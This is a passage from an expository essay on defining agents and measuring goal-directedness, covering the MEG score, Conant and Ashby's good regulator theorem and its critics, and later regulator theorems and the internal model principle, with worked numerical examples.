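P(*b* | agent) is calculated by averaging over possible goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the details. Simpler utility functions get more weight, and the agent is assumed to usually take the best action but sometimes act at random. Orseau and colleagues illustrated the method with the paths of an object in a small grid-world, a simulated board of squares.

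As a simplified example, suppose an object meets ten different situations, has two possible moves in each, and moves toward food every time. Assume that agent and device have equal prior probabilities. If every table of ten responses is equally likely for a device, a device has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or about 0.001, of behaving this way. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of having the goal "reach the food", and that an agent with this goal makes the right move 95 percent of the time. Ignoring other goals, an agent's chance of behaving this way is 0.01 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.006. The probability that the object is an agent is then about 86 percent. After only two situations, that probability would have been about 3 percent.

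The result depends heavily on the prior weights. Suppose a rock stays where it is in ten situations, and we imagine that it could have moved. If we give "stay here" a weight of 1 percent among goals, the rock gets the same 86 percent probability of being an agent. This calculation wrongly treats all tables of responses as equally likely, even though "always stay" is unusually simple. If we give that rule a weight of 10 percent among devices, the probability falls to about 6 percent. Orseau and colleagues therefore describe the probability as subjective and the definition of agency as relative.

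Even so, this comparison can favour either explanation, which makes it more informative than asking whether some utility function fits, since one always does. But because the comparison uses only behaviour, it gives the chess program and the lookup table the same probability of being an agent.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett but produce a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), instead of a probability. It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it is optimizing a given utility function. The procedure has four steps:

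1. Build a causal model of the situation, which includes the system's decisions and what they affect.
2. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function *U* that depends on some target variable.
3. For every level of expected utility the system could attain, find the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This allows for agents of any competence.
4. Find which of these model policies predicts the system's decisions best, and compare its predictions with those of a uniform guess.

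In symbols, if *π* is the system's policy, *π′* is a model policy and each decision *D* has |*D*| options, then

MEG(*π*) = max over *π′* of E[Σ (log *π′*(*D* | what *D* depends on) − log(1/|*D*|))],

where the sum is over the decisions and the expectation is over what happens when the system follows *π*.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is

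0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A uniform guess gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that their goal-directedness score stays the same if we change the unit or zero point of the utility function. The score is never negative, and it is zero if the system can't affect the target. When the utility function is unknown, we take the highest score over a chosen class of utility functions.

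They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where a simulated agent must reach a goal without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it. The score fell as they made the agent's policy more random. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured policies optimal for each version. The score for the official goal fell, because many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high when they considered other utility functions, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted its path better.

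Shah's problem returns if we choose the wrong variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. They avoid this by choosing target variables that exclude the actions. The alternating system's score also depends heavily on which variables we choose. From the central room, the system goes left and right equally often. If utility depends only on the current room, no model policy predicts these turns better than chance, so the system scores zero. If utility can also depend on the previous room visited, a model policy can predict every turn after the first, so the system gets the maximum score for each of those turns.

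A rock with only one option scores zero, since there is nothing to predict. If we include moving away as a second option, which the rock never takes, it scores 0.69 for the goal of staying in place. The thermostat scores 0.69 for each decision if we measure how it affects the room's temperature. It gets the same score when we replace the heater with an air conditioner, because a system that perfectly minimizes a utility function scores as high as one that perfectly maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases. Even then, replacing the heater would take the thermostat from the highest possible score to the lowest without changing its policy.

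MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their score. It covers only the circumstances in which the system normally operates, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different places. They suggest that studying a system under interventions might separate its true goals from those that only happen to predict its usual behaviour. They also think that understanding its internal mechanism could help, though methods for doing this with neural networks are still immature.

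*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and also finds difficulties with looking for goals inside a system. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. MEG does depend on which decisions and targets an observer chooses. But once these are fixed, the score is a matter of fact, and two observers who disagree about a mouse can check whether cheese predicts its movements. Such a measure can show that a system is goal-directed toward one thing and not another, but the observer still has to decide which things to look for.

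## The good regulator theorem and the charge that it is nearly vacuous

Coherence theorems describe an agent's choices but not what produces them. The good regulator theorem appears to go further, by describing what is inside the agent. A regulator is a system whose outputs keep some outcome within bounds or low in variation, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that anything that does this well must be a model of what it regulates.

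Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and Conant was an engineer. According to their abstract, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". "Isomorphic" normally means having exactly the same structure. Conant and Ashby concluded that someone designing a regulator, for example to manage the traffic around an airport, can start by building a model without worrying that the work will be wasted. They also concluded that the brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

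Many researchers have taken the good regulator theorem as a claim about the structure of every competent agent. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that they are mistaken because the theorem defines "model" far too permissively. Thobani's examples of this reading include psychologists who cite the theorem as proof that the brain needs a model of its environment, and a paper of advice for new robotics students that cites it to show that learning the best policy entails learning a model.

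### Regulation and entropy

In Conant and Ashby's setup, the state *S* of the system and the response *R* of the regulator together determine the outcome *Z*. They illustrate this with a hunter who fires at a pheasant. *R* is what happens in the hunter's brain, *S* is everything else that affects the shot, such as the movement of the bird and the gun, and *Z* is whether the shot hits. The state is random, with fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state, written p(*R* | *S*). The outcome is *Z* = *ψ*(*R*, *S*), where *ψ* is a fixed function.

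Conant and Ashby considered several ways to define success. One could list the good outcomes and require that the regulator always produce one of them. If the outcomes are numbers, one could instead require that they stay close to a target. For the theorem, they chose to measure how unpredictable the outcome is, using Shannon's entropy:

H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*)

Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has about 0.47 bits, and three equally likely outcomes have about 1.585 bits. Entropy has the advantage of applying to outcomes that aren't numbers, such as the species of fish that a trawler catches. In Conant and Ashby's sense, an optimal regulator makes H(*Z*) as low as possible.

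### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby proved that the response of the simplest optimal regulator is a function *h*(*s*) of the system's state *s*. "Simplest" here means free of unnecessary randomness.

The proof depends on a basic fact about entropy. If we take some probability from one outcome and give it to another that is at least as likely, the entropy falls. For example, changing a 50–50 chance to 60–40 reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.97. The argument then has two steps:

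1. The lemma: in any state that can occur, every response that an optimal regulator might give leads to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in state *s* it sometimes gives a response that leads to *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. We could then alter the regulator so that in this state it gives the first response more often and the second less often, or the reverse, whichever makes the total probabilities of *z*₁ and *z*₂ more unequal. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal.
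2. Removing surplus randomness: the regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. For each state, pick one of these responses and have the regulator always give it. The outcomes don't change, so neither does their entropy. The regulator now has exactly one response to each state, which makes *R* a function of *S*.

Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities. They said that dropping this assumption would complicate the proof without affecting it in any essential way. They were right, because the lemma compares a regulator only with a slightly altered version of itself, so it doesn't matter whether another optimal regulator produces different outcomes.

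### A regulator that has to track the state

Suppose *S* is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the regulator can respond with 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is the remainder when we divide *S* + *R* by 3:

*Z* = (*S* + *R*) mod 3

If the regulator always responds with 0, then *Z* equals *S*, and the entropy is 1.585 bits. If it responds with −*S* mod 3, the outcome is always 0, and so is the entropy:

| *S* | *R* | *Z* |
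|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose this regulator were less reliable, and responded to state 0 with 0 half of the time and with 1 the other half. *Z* would then be 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. By the lemma, this regulator can't be optimal, and moving all of the probability back to the response 0 would improve it.

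Surplus randomness can arise if we give the regulator a fourth response, 3, which has the same effect as 0 because we only look at the remainder. When the state is 0, the regulator can toss a coin to choose between 0 and 3 and still be optimal. The second step of the proof replaces this regulator with one that always picks the same number in that state.

More than one rule is optimal in this example. Responding with 1 − *S* always produces the outcome 1, and responding with 2 − *S* always produces the outcome 2, so both rules give an outcome entropy of zero. The theorem still holds, since each rule is a function of *S*. But a regulator that tossed a coin each time to choose between them would give an outcome entropy of 1 bit.

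In this example it is fairly natural to say that the regulator models the system. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the response 2 can infer that the state is 1, because each state needs a different response to produce the same outcome. We chose a function *ψ* with this property, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### A regulator that ignores the state

Now suppose that the outcome is the regulator's response, *Z* = *R*. Any variation in the response is then variation in the outcome, so the entropy is zero exactly when the regulator always gives the same response, whether 0, 1 or 2. Every optimal regulator therefore ignores the state.

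By Conant and Ashby's definition, a regulator that always responds with 0 is a model of the system, because a constant response is still a function of *S*. For the same reason, it would be a model of any other system, including the weather and the stock market.

Thobani gives a more concrete example. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, and the ground slopes so that the ball rolls in whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at some arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. It never fails, and its angle is a (constant) function of where the hole is, but it doesn't model the hole's location in any interesting sense.

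### What the theorem means by "model"

These examples show how little the definition requires. *R* is a model of *S* if *R* is a function of *S*, and the function can discard any amount of information about the state. A regulator that copies the state exactly also qualifies. For example, if the outcome is (*R* − *S*) mod 3, then *R* = *S* is an optimal rule, and a wire that carries a signal from one end to the other could implement it.

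The word "isomorphic" in the abstract suggests much more. If two things are isomorphic in the usual sense, we can recover either from the other. The constant regulator is a function of the state, but we can't work out the state from a response that is always 0.

Someone who models a system usually also wants to know what would happen if they acted differently. The regulator −*S* mod 3 is a list of three responses, and it doesn't include what would happen if the regulator responded with 1 in state 1. That information is in *ψ*, which gives the outcome 2, and the theorem doesn't imply that a regulator contains *ψ*. In reinforcement learning, where researchers train systems by rewarding them, such a list is a policy, while a model predicts the next state for each action the system might take. In these terms, Conant and Ashby proved a result about policies that has no bearing on whether a system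 needs a model.

They proved something close to a familiar point about policies, which is that a regulator never needs to act at random if it knows the state. Suppose we score each outcome by its utility instead of measuring entropy. For each state, we can then pick a response with the highest utility and always give it, which makes *R* a function of *S* with hardly any proof. Minimizing entropy leads to the same conclusion but takes more work to prove, because entropy depends on the probabilities of all the outcomes together, so we can't treat each state separately.

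### Access to the state

The proof lets us choose any probabilities p(*R* | *S*). As Wentworth has pointed out, this assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state. The response's dependence on the state is then unsurprising, because the regulator receives the state as its input.

The conclusion can be false when the regulator lacks perfect information. Suppose that the regulator in the first example has only a sensor reading *X*, which matches *S* 90 percent of the time and shows each of the two wrong values 5 percent of the time. If it responds with −*X* mod 3, the outcome is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 or 2 with probability 0.05 each, so the entropy is about 0.57 bits. This is the lowest entropy possible with this sensor, and the only other rules that achieve it shift all of these responses by the same amount. But *R* is no longer a function of *S*, because when the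 state is 0, the response is usually 0 but occasionally 1 or 2. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this regulator isn't a model of the system, even though it is optimal given its sensor. A regulator that ignored the sensor and always responded with 0 would be a model, although its outcomes would have a higher entropy of 1.585 bits.

The theorem has more content if the regulator doesn't receive the state directly but has enough information to work it out. Conant and Ashby describe a system and a regulator that both respond to the same disturbance. Suppose a storm and a strike would each leave an airport with one open runway, and two holding patterns are equally good. A controller could use one pattern for storms and the other for strikes. The simplest optimal controller uses the same pattern for both, because its choice depends only on how the disturbance affects the runways.

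Even then, the controller only behaves as if it first works out the state of the runways and then decides what to do. It might have a separate rule for each kind of disturbance and never represent the runways at all. Wentworth later proved a different theorem, with extra conditions under which a regulator has to store information about the state.

### Low entropy and good outcomes

In their introduction, Conant and Ashby describe regulation as producing good outcomes, such as a safe landing or a shot that hits the pheasant. The theorem omits the set of good outcomes and uses only the entropy of the outcomes, which is the same for a hunter who always hits and one who always misses.

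In an online discussion of the theorem, a commenter imagined a city whose streets fill with litter unless someone intervenes. Suppose a cleaning service keeps the streets clean on 80 percent of days and fails on the rest. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.72 bits. If the service does nothing, the streets are full of litter every day and the entropy is zero. Doing nothing is therefore the better policy by the theorem's standard, which favors lower entropy. This policy is also a constant function of the state, so it counts as a model of the city.

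One reply in that discussion was that a good regulator is "good" at keeping things regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy is the same as high utility. This is a fair reading of the theorem, since they state their definition openly. A reviewer of Thobani's paper suggested that Conant and Ashby may have seen holding the outcome steady as the hard part and choosing where to hold it as a separate matter. That is often true of machines. An engineer who can keep a room within half a degree of 40 °C can probably keep it within half a degree of 20 °C. It is not true of the city, where keeping the streets clean is harder than keeping them dirty.

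Replacing entropy with utility or a set of good outcomes would meet the objection, and the regulator's response could still be a function of the state. The choice of entropy therefore makes the theorem a poor account of good regulation, but it doesn't explain why the theorem shows so little about models.

### The word "every"

Conant and Ashby's title refers to every good regulator, but their theorem covers only the simplest ones. They acknowledge in their comments on the proof that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they write that all of these are unnecessarily complex. Thobani states the result more cautiously: if a system has any good regulator, then it has at least one whose response is a function of the state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, also object that the theorem is narrower than its title. They add that artificial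 life researchers have built many simple artificial creatures that perform tasks without any apparent model.

Calling the other regulators unnecessarily complex is also questionable. Simplicity here means only that the response is less random once we know the state. Someone who never drops a ball, but catches it sometimes with the left hand and sometimes with the right, would be a simpler regulator if they always used the same hand. Thobani notes that a regulator without noise could be harder to design than one with some noise. Most physical devices are slightly noisy, and removing harmless noise wastes effort.

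Some readers have had trouble finding the theorem in the paper. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck trying to read it, because Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and don't clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion. He offered a guess at the core of the argument instead. His criticism is mainly of the exposition, since the paper contains both steps of the proof and they are valid. But the unclear exposition may help explain how a result cited by more than 1,700 works acquired a reputation for proving what its title claims.

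### Predictions that something uses

Thobani says that when a definition turns out to cover almost everything, we can look for a better definition, give up the concept, or accept that the concept applies much more widely than we thought.

Thobani prefers to look for a better definition, and proposes that a model must make predictions about the target system that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. A constant response predicts nothing, so the putter fixed at 63 degrees is not a model of the hole's location. Requiring only that we can infer the system's state from the regulator's state would be too weak. We can infer the height of the ground under a bicycle's wheel from the length of its suspension spring, but only because the ground is pushing on the spring at that moment. We could not use the spring to predict how the ground will rise and fall further along the road.

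Another of Thobani's examples is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach for good, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Suppose the rock also emits radiation in a pattern that changes reliably, so it contains a kind of clock. The height of the current wave can then be worked out from the rock's position, which shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its clock, which shows how many waves have come since. If we group the rock's states in the right way, it counts as a model even under the stricter definition in the internal model principle, a later family of results from control theory.

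Thobani argues that nobody could use the rock to predict the waves, because sorting its states into the right groups would take an infinitely long list. That is doubtful for waves this regular, since anyone who could count the clock's ticks would only need to know whether the number was odd or even. The more convincing reason is that the rock does nothing with the information. Its position and radiation would be the same if the waves stopped alternating after the first one.

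Thobani's proposal comes much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model", but it makes defining agents by their models circular. If a model is something that an agent uses, we need to know what an agent is before we can identify models. One could avoid the circle by requiring only that some other part of the system respond to the predictions and perform worse without them. But this would be a claim about internal mechanism, which can't be derived from the good regulator theorem because the theorem has no premises about mechanism.

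Virgo and colleagues choose the third response. They replace Conant and Ashby's definition with one on which a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about its environment. They prove that every good regulator has a model in this sense, but accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer has to attribute the same belief to it at all times, roughly that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with each new clue. On this account, asking whether a system has a model is less informative than asking how much the model depends on what happens to the system.

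### What can be said for the theorem

Conant and Ashby recognize that "model" is hard to define. They consider a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map on which only the connections are accurate, and find no natural boundary between models and other things. They report the same difficulty with "isomorphism". They say that one could assert almost anything, including their own title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", but they believe their definition is still worth stating.

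The new concept does badly by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, though, because the uses Conant and Ashby had in mind depend on the old one. They conclude that there can "no longer be question" that the brain models its environment. If this means only that a brain free of unnecessary noise would respond the same way whenever its environment was in the same state, it gives neurophysiologists little idea what to look for. If it means that the brain contains something like a map, the theorem doesn't support it.

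The theorem is more useful to someone designing a regulator. With three states and three possible responses, there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to the responses but only 27 functions from states to responses. A designer who wants to minimize entropy is sure to find an optimal regulator by checking those 27. In the first example, three of them bring the entropy to zero. Conant and Ashby mention this benefit, and add that the state's probabilities may change over time if they change slowly, and that the best function will then change with them. The lemma is also correct, and it isn't completely obvious, since a regulator's response in one state can affect which response is best in another.

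### The thermostat and the lookup table

To apply the theorem to a thermostat, suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or mild. Without heating, the room is at 15 degrees in cold weather and 20 in mild weather, and the heater adds 5 degrees. The optimal regulator turns the heater on in cold weather and off in mild weather, which keeps the room at 20 degrees. Leaving the heater on or off all the time gives the room's temperature an entropy of 1 bit. We can tell the weather from whether the heater is on, so the regulator is a model of the weather in a slightly more interesting sense than the constant is.

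If someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner that cools the room by 5 degrees, the same rule leaves the room at 10 degrees in cold weather and 20 in mild weather. The rule is no longer optimal, but the response is still a function of the weather, so the thermostat is as much a model as before. A regulator can therefore be a model in this sense and still regulate badly.

Real thermostats respond to the temperature of the room, and Conant and Ashby discuss this kind of regulation separately. A device that corrects errors can't reduce the entropy to zero, because the temperature has to change before the device reacts. They compare it with a centre in a cow's brain that generates heat when the blood cools. The cow mostly relies on a better method, in which its skin detects a stream of ice-cold air and its brain temperature rises without falling first. If we take the state to be the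 temperature of the room, we don't need the theorem to know that a thermostat's response is a function of the state, because someone built it to switch on below a set temperature.

A lookup table meets the theorem's conclusion exactly, since a function from states to responses is a table with one row for each state. For any regulation problem of this kind, some lookup table therefore does as well as any regulator can. By Conant and Ashby's measure, a table with 10³⁰ rows is as simple as a short program, because neither acts at random. The theorem thus proves that a table is enough when the state is known, yet people cite it to show that competent systems need an internal model.

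The definition also gives implausible results for two of the other test cases. A rock's behaviour is a constant function of the sugar concentration around it, so the rock counts as a model of the sugar. The movements of an *E. coli* cell are partly random, so they are not a function of the concentration, and the cell does not count as a model of the sugar even though, unlike the rock, it finds the sugar.

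## Stronger versions of the regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby assumed that the regulator sees the state of the system, and they counted any response that depends only on that state as a model. Later authors proved stronger theorems by changing one or both of these premises.

### Regulators that see only part of the state

A regulator whose sensor is right 90 percent of the time can be optimal without counting as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, because it sometimes responds differently to the same state. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) solved this problem by relating the response to the posterior, the probability distribution over the state given what the regulator has observed.

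Suppose the regulator observes *X* and then chooses the response with the highest expected utility, where the outcome depends only on the response and the state *S*. The observation affects which response is best only by changing the probabilities of *S*. If two observations lead to the same posterior over *S*, the same responses are best after both, and a regulator without unnecessary variation gives the same response to both. Its response is therefore a function of the posterior. For example, if a light next to the sensor flashes at random, the simplest optimal regulator ignores it.

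Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy, since its best response to one observation can depend on its responses to others. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that it does. Suppose that after some observation the regulator gives one response with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distribution we would get if it always gave the first response and the one we would get if it always gave the second. The entropy of a mixture of two different distributions is higher than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the fixed responses gives lower entropy than the random choice. The same argument applies to a regulator that responds differently to two observations with the same posterior. The proof also covers outcomes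 that depend partly on chance.

Harwood states that these results concern the regulator's behaviour, not its structure. The regulator behaves as if it calculates the posterior and then ignores everything else, but it may really be just a list that pairs sensor readings with responses.

### Remembering for a later decision

Wentworth's main theorem is about what the regulator stores. Events happen in this order:

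1. The regulator receives data *X* about the state *S*.
2. It stores a summary *M* and loses access to the data.
3. It learns *Y*, which determines the decision problem it faces.
4. It chooses a response using only *M* and *Y*.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator maximizes expected utility exactly.
- The data arrive before the decision problem, so the regulator has to store whatever it will need.
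- *M* contains as little information as possible without making any decision worse.
- The decision problems are varied enough. Whenever two sets of data lead to different posteriors, there is at least one *Y* for which the best responses differ.

If these conditions hold, *M* has the same value after two sets of data if and only if both sets lead to the same posterior. We can therefore work out the posterior from *M*, and *M* from the posterior. This correspondence is much closer to the usual meaning of "isomorphic" than anything Conant and Ashby proved.

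The proof is short if we assume that every decision problem has only one best response. Wentworth argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

1. Suppose two sets of data lead to different posteriors. By the fourth condition, some *Y* requires different responses. The regulator learns the same *Y* in both cases, so it can respond differently only if *M* is different.
2. Suppose they lead to the same posterior. Every decision problem then has the same best response in both cases. Storing different values of *M* would take up memory without improving any decision, which the third condition excludes.

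As an example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.3, and the two are equally likely beforehand. The regulator sees three flips, which can come out in eight ways. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7, so the order of the flips doesn't matter:

| Heads in three flips | Chance of this many heads | Posterior for the 0.7 coin |
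|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.185 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.93 |

Someone then offers the regulator a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is the 0.7 coin, at a price of 20, 50 or 80 cents. It should buy the ticket if the posterior is higher than the price. After no heads it should always refuse, after one head it should buy only at 20 cents, after two heads at 20 or 50 cents, and after three heads at any of these prices. Any two of the four posteriors call for different decisions at some price, so *M* needs four values. Four are enough for the eight possible sequences, because the order of the flips doesn't affect the posterior. Storing the exact sequence would take 2.95 bits on average, while storing the number of heads takes 1.95.

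If the ticket always costs 50 cents, the regulator needs to know only whether there were at least two heads. *M* then needs only two values (one bit), and we can no longer work out the posterior from it.

In that case, the regulator has stored only its decision. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues more generally that a regulator only needs to model what affects its utility, which is why some reinforcement learning systems can do well without a model of their environment. According to the post, the regulator theorems follow easily from the fact that the posterior is the smallest summary that keeps everything the data reveal about the state. Wentworth commented that he agreed entirely about Conant and Ashby's theorem and at least somewhat about his own. His theorem does add that a system would need that summary because it doesn't yet know what it will have to decide.

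The theorem also requires the regulator to be exactly optimal. If the three ticket prices are equally likely, the best regulator gains 16.3 cents per round on average. One that remembers only whether there were at least two heads gains 14.7 cents. An engineer might well accept that loss to save memory, but the theorem doesn't cover the second regulator, because the third condition lets a regulator save memory only when doing so doesn't reduce its average gain.

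One reader took the theorem to show that, under plausible conditions, neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. Such tasks may well satisfy the condition about varied decisions. But training rarely makes a network exactly optimal and doesn't necessarily make it store as little information as possible, so the theorem is suggestive but doesn't prove the claim.

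Unlike the earlier results, this one makes a structural claim, about the contents of the regulator's memory. However, it assumes that the regulator has a separate memory, which anyone applying the result to a real system has to find. It also allows any encoding, so a tally of heads counts as a posterior even though it contains no probabilities. The regulator can use the tally without further calculation, by looking up its decision in a table with one entry for each of the twelve combinations of tally and price.

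### How much information regulation requires

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved a result that doesn't require the regulator to be optimal. They compared regulators that respond to the state with regulators that act without observing it, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a post explaining the theorem, calls "blind". Earplugs are blind because they reduce noise without detecting it, whereas noise-cancelling headphones detect the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave that cancels it.

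The theorem uses mutual information. If *R* is the response, then I(*S*; *R*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *R*), which is how much our uncertainty about the state falls when we learn the response. If *Z* is the final state, then

H(*S*) − H(*Z*) ≤ *B* + I(*S*; *R*),

where *B* is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind regulator could achieve, whatever the initial probabilities. A regulator that removes two bits more than *B* must therefore give responses that carry at least two bits of information about the state.

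The thermostat that heats a room from 15 to 20 degrees in cold weather, and leaves it at 20 in mild weather, reduces the entropy by one bit. Leaving the heater on or off all the time wouldn't reduce it, so *B* is zero. By the theorem, the thermostat's response must carry at least one bit about the initial temperature. It carries exactly one, because the heater comes on only when the room is cold.

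The post gives an example in which a blind regulator can reduce entropy. A computer picks five random bits and a player types five bits. If the two strings match, the result is 00000. Otherwise, it is the computer's string. A blind player can only reduce the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94, while a player who sees the whole string can copy it and always get 00000. In this game *B* is 1 bit, because if the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player could remove 1 bit of entropy by typing 11111, which always gives 00000. A player who removes all 5 bits of entropy must therefore use at least 4 bits of information.

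Having information doesn't guarantee success. A player who sees the string and types it with every bit flipped has five bits of information but never gets a match, so the entropy stays at 5 bits. The post suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. Even a wire that copies its input has mutual information with it. The theorem also uses the same measure of success as Conant and Ashby, so it doesn't distinguish a useful outcome from a predictable bad one.

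Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces entropy with *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. This makes it possible to study a single run without assuming probabilities for the world's states. Ruffini treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* as two programs that interact, and defines Δ as the complexity of the world's output when the regulator is off minus its complexity when the regulator is on. The regulator is good if Δ is positive. It has a model of the world if the two programs share information, meaning that

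I(*W* : *R*) = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*)

is positive. In other words, we can describe the two programs more briefly together than separately. Ruffini assumes that a program becomes half as likely beforehand for each extra bit of length, and proves that, for some constant *C*,

P(*W*, *R* | output) ≤ *C* · 2^(I(*W* : *R*) − Δ).

Ruffini concludes that as Δ grows, it becomes exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information. This doesn't follow, because the bound applies to each pair of programs separately and there may be a great many pairs. Suppose a radio would play 1,000 random bits of static, but a regulator presses the mute button. Δ is about 1,000, and any particular combination of static and mute-presser is extremely unlikely. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible stretches of static, so it can still be quite likely that the regulator is a mute-presser,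 which shares almost no information with any of them. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem avoids this problem by subtracting what a blind regulator could achieve, whereas Ruffini's only compares the regulator with no regulator.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which concerns controllers that reduce an error to exactly zero. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham presented it in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

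For example, a heater has to keep a room at 20 degrees, and a cold draught would otherwise keep it at 10. The controller measures the error *e*, the number of degrees the room is below 20, and the heater warms the room by *k* degrees for each degree of error. The room settles where *e* = 10 − *ke*, so *e* = 10/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 4, the room stays 2 degrees too cold. A larger *k* makes the error smaller but never zero.

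An integrator instead keeps a running total. At each step, it adds half of the current error to the heat it is already supplying. The error falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and on toward zero, and the integrator ends up supplying 10 degrees of heat with no error to respond to. It can do this because the draught is constant, and its total also stays constant when there is nothing to add. In this limited sense, it contains a model of the draught. If the draught became one degree colder at every step, the integrator would settle into lagging by 2 degrees. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls once a day, a controller needs a component that oscillates with the same period.

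A heater fixed to add 10 degrees would also keep the room at exactly 20, but only until the heater weakened or the draught changed. Francis and Wonham exclude such cases by requiring that regulation stay perfect when the system's parameters change slightly. They proved that a linear regulator that meets this requirement must use feedback, and that its feedback loop must contain a model of the process that generates the disturbances and target signals. The controller doesn't have to reproduce the dynamics of the room.

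Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that doesn't require linearity. It assumes that:

- from any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches a pattern determined by the outside process, and regulation is then perfect;
- the controller receives outside input only when there is an error;
- one could identify the state of the outside process by watching the controller for long enough.

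Let *d* be the state of the outside process, *f*(*d*) its next state, and *c*(*d*) the state of the controller when the outside process is in state *d*. While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, according to some rule *g*. Therefore

*c*(*f*(*d*)) = *g*(*c*(*d*)),

which means that the controller's states change in step with those of the outside process. Two outside states also can't correspond to the same controller state. If they did, the controller would behave identically from then on, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching it. The controller therefore contains a full copy of the outside process's dynamics.

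Without the third assumption, a controller that never changes state would satisfy the equation. Thobani's objection that the term "model" is too permissive applies to this principle as well as to Conant and Ashby's theorem.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine the other assumptions. They note that many controllers need outside input even when they are on target. For example, if random gusts keep pushing a room's temperature toward the edge of its permitted range, the controller has to react before the temperature leaves that range. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that the state of the outside process eventually determines the state of everything else. Without it, they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including the room and the controller itself. For them, a model is a correspondence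 that a theorist finds between two systems, not a mechanism inside one of them.

The principle is still closer to a structural claim than Conant and Ashby's theorem is, because it concerns how the controller's own state changes. But it doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat. As Ruffini notes, a thermostat that only turns a heater on and off keeps the temperature cycling within a narrow band, so its regulation is never perfect and it doesn't need an integrator.

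### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Virgo and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions by saying that a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs.

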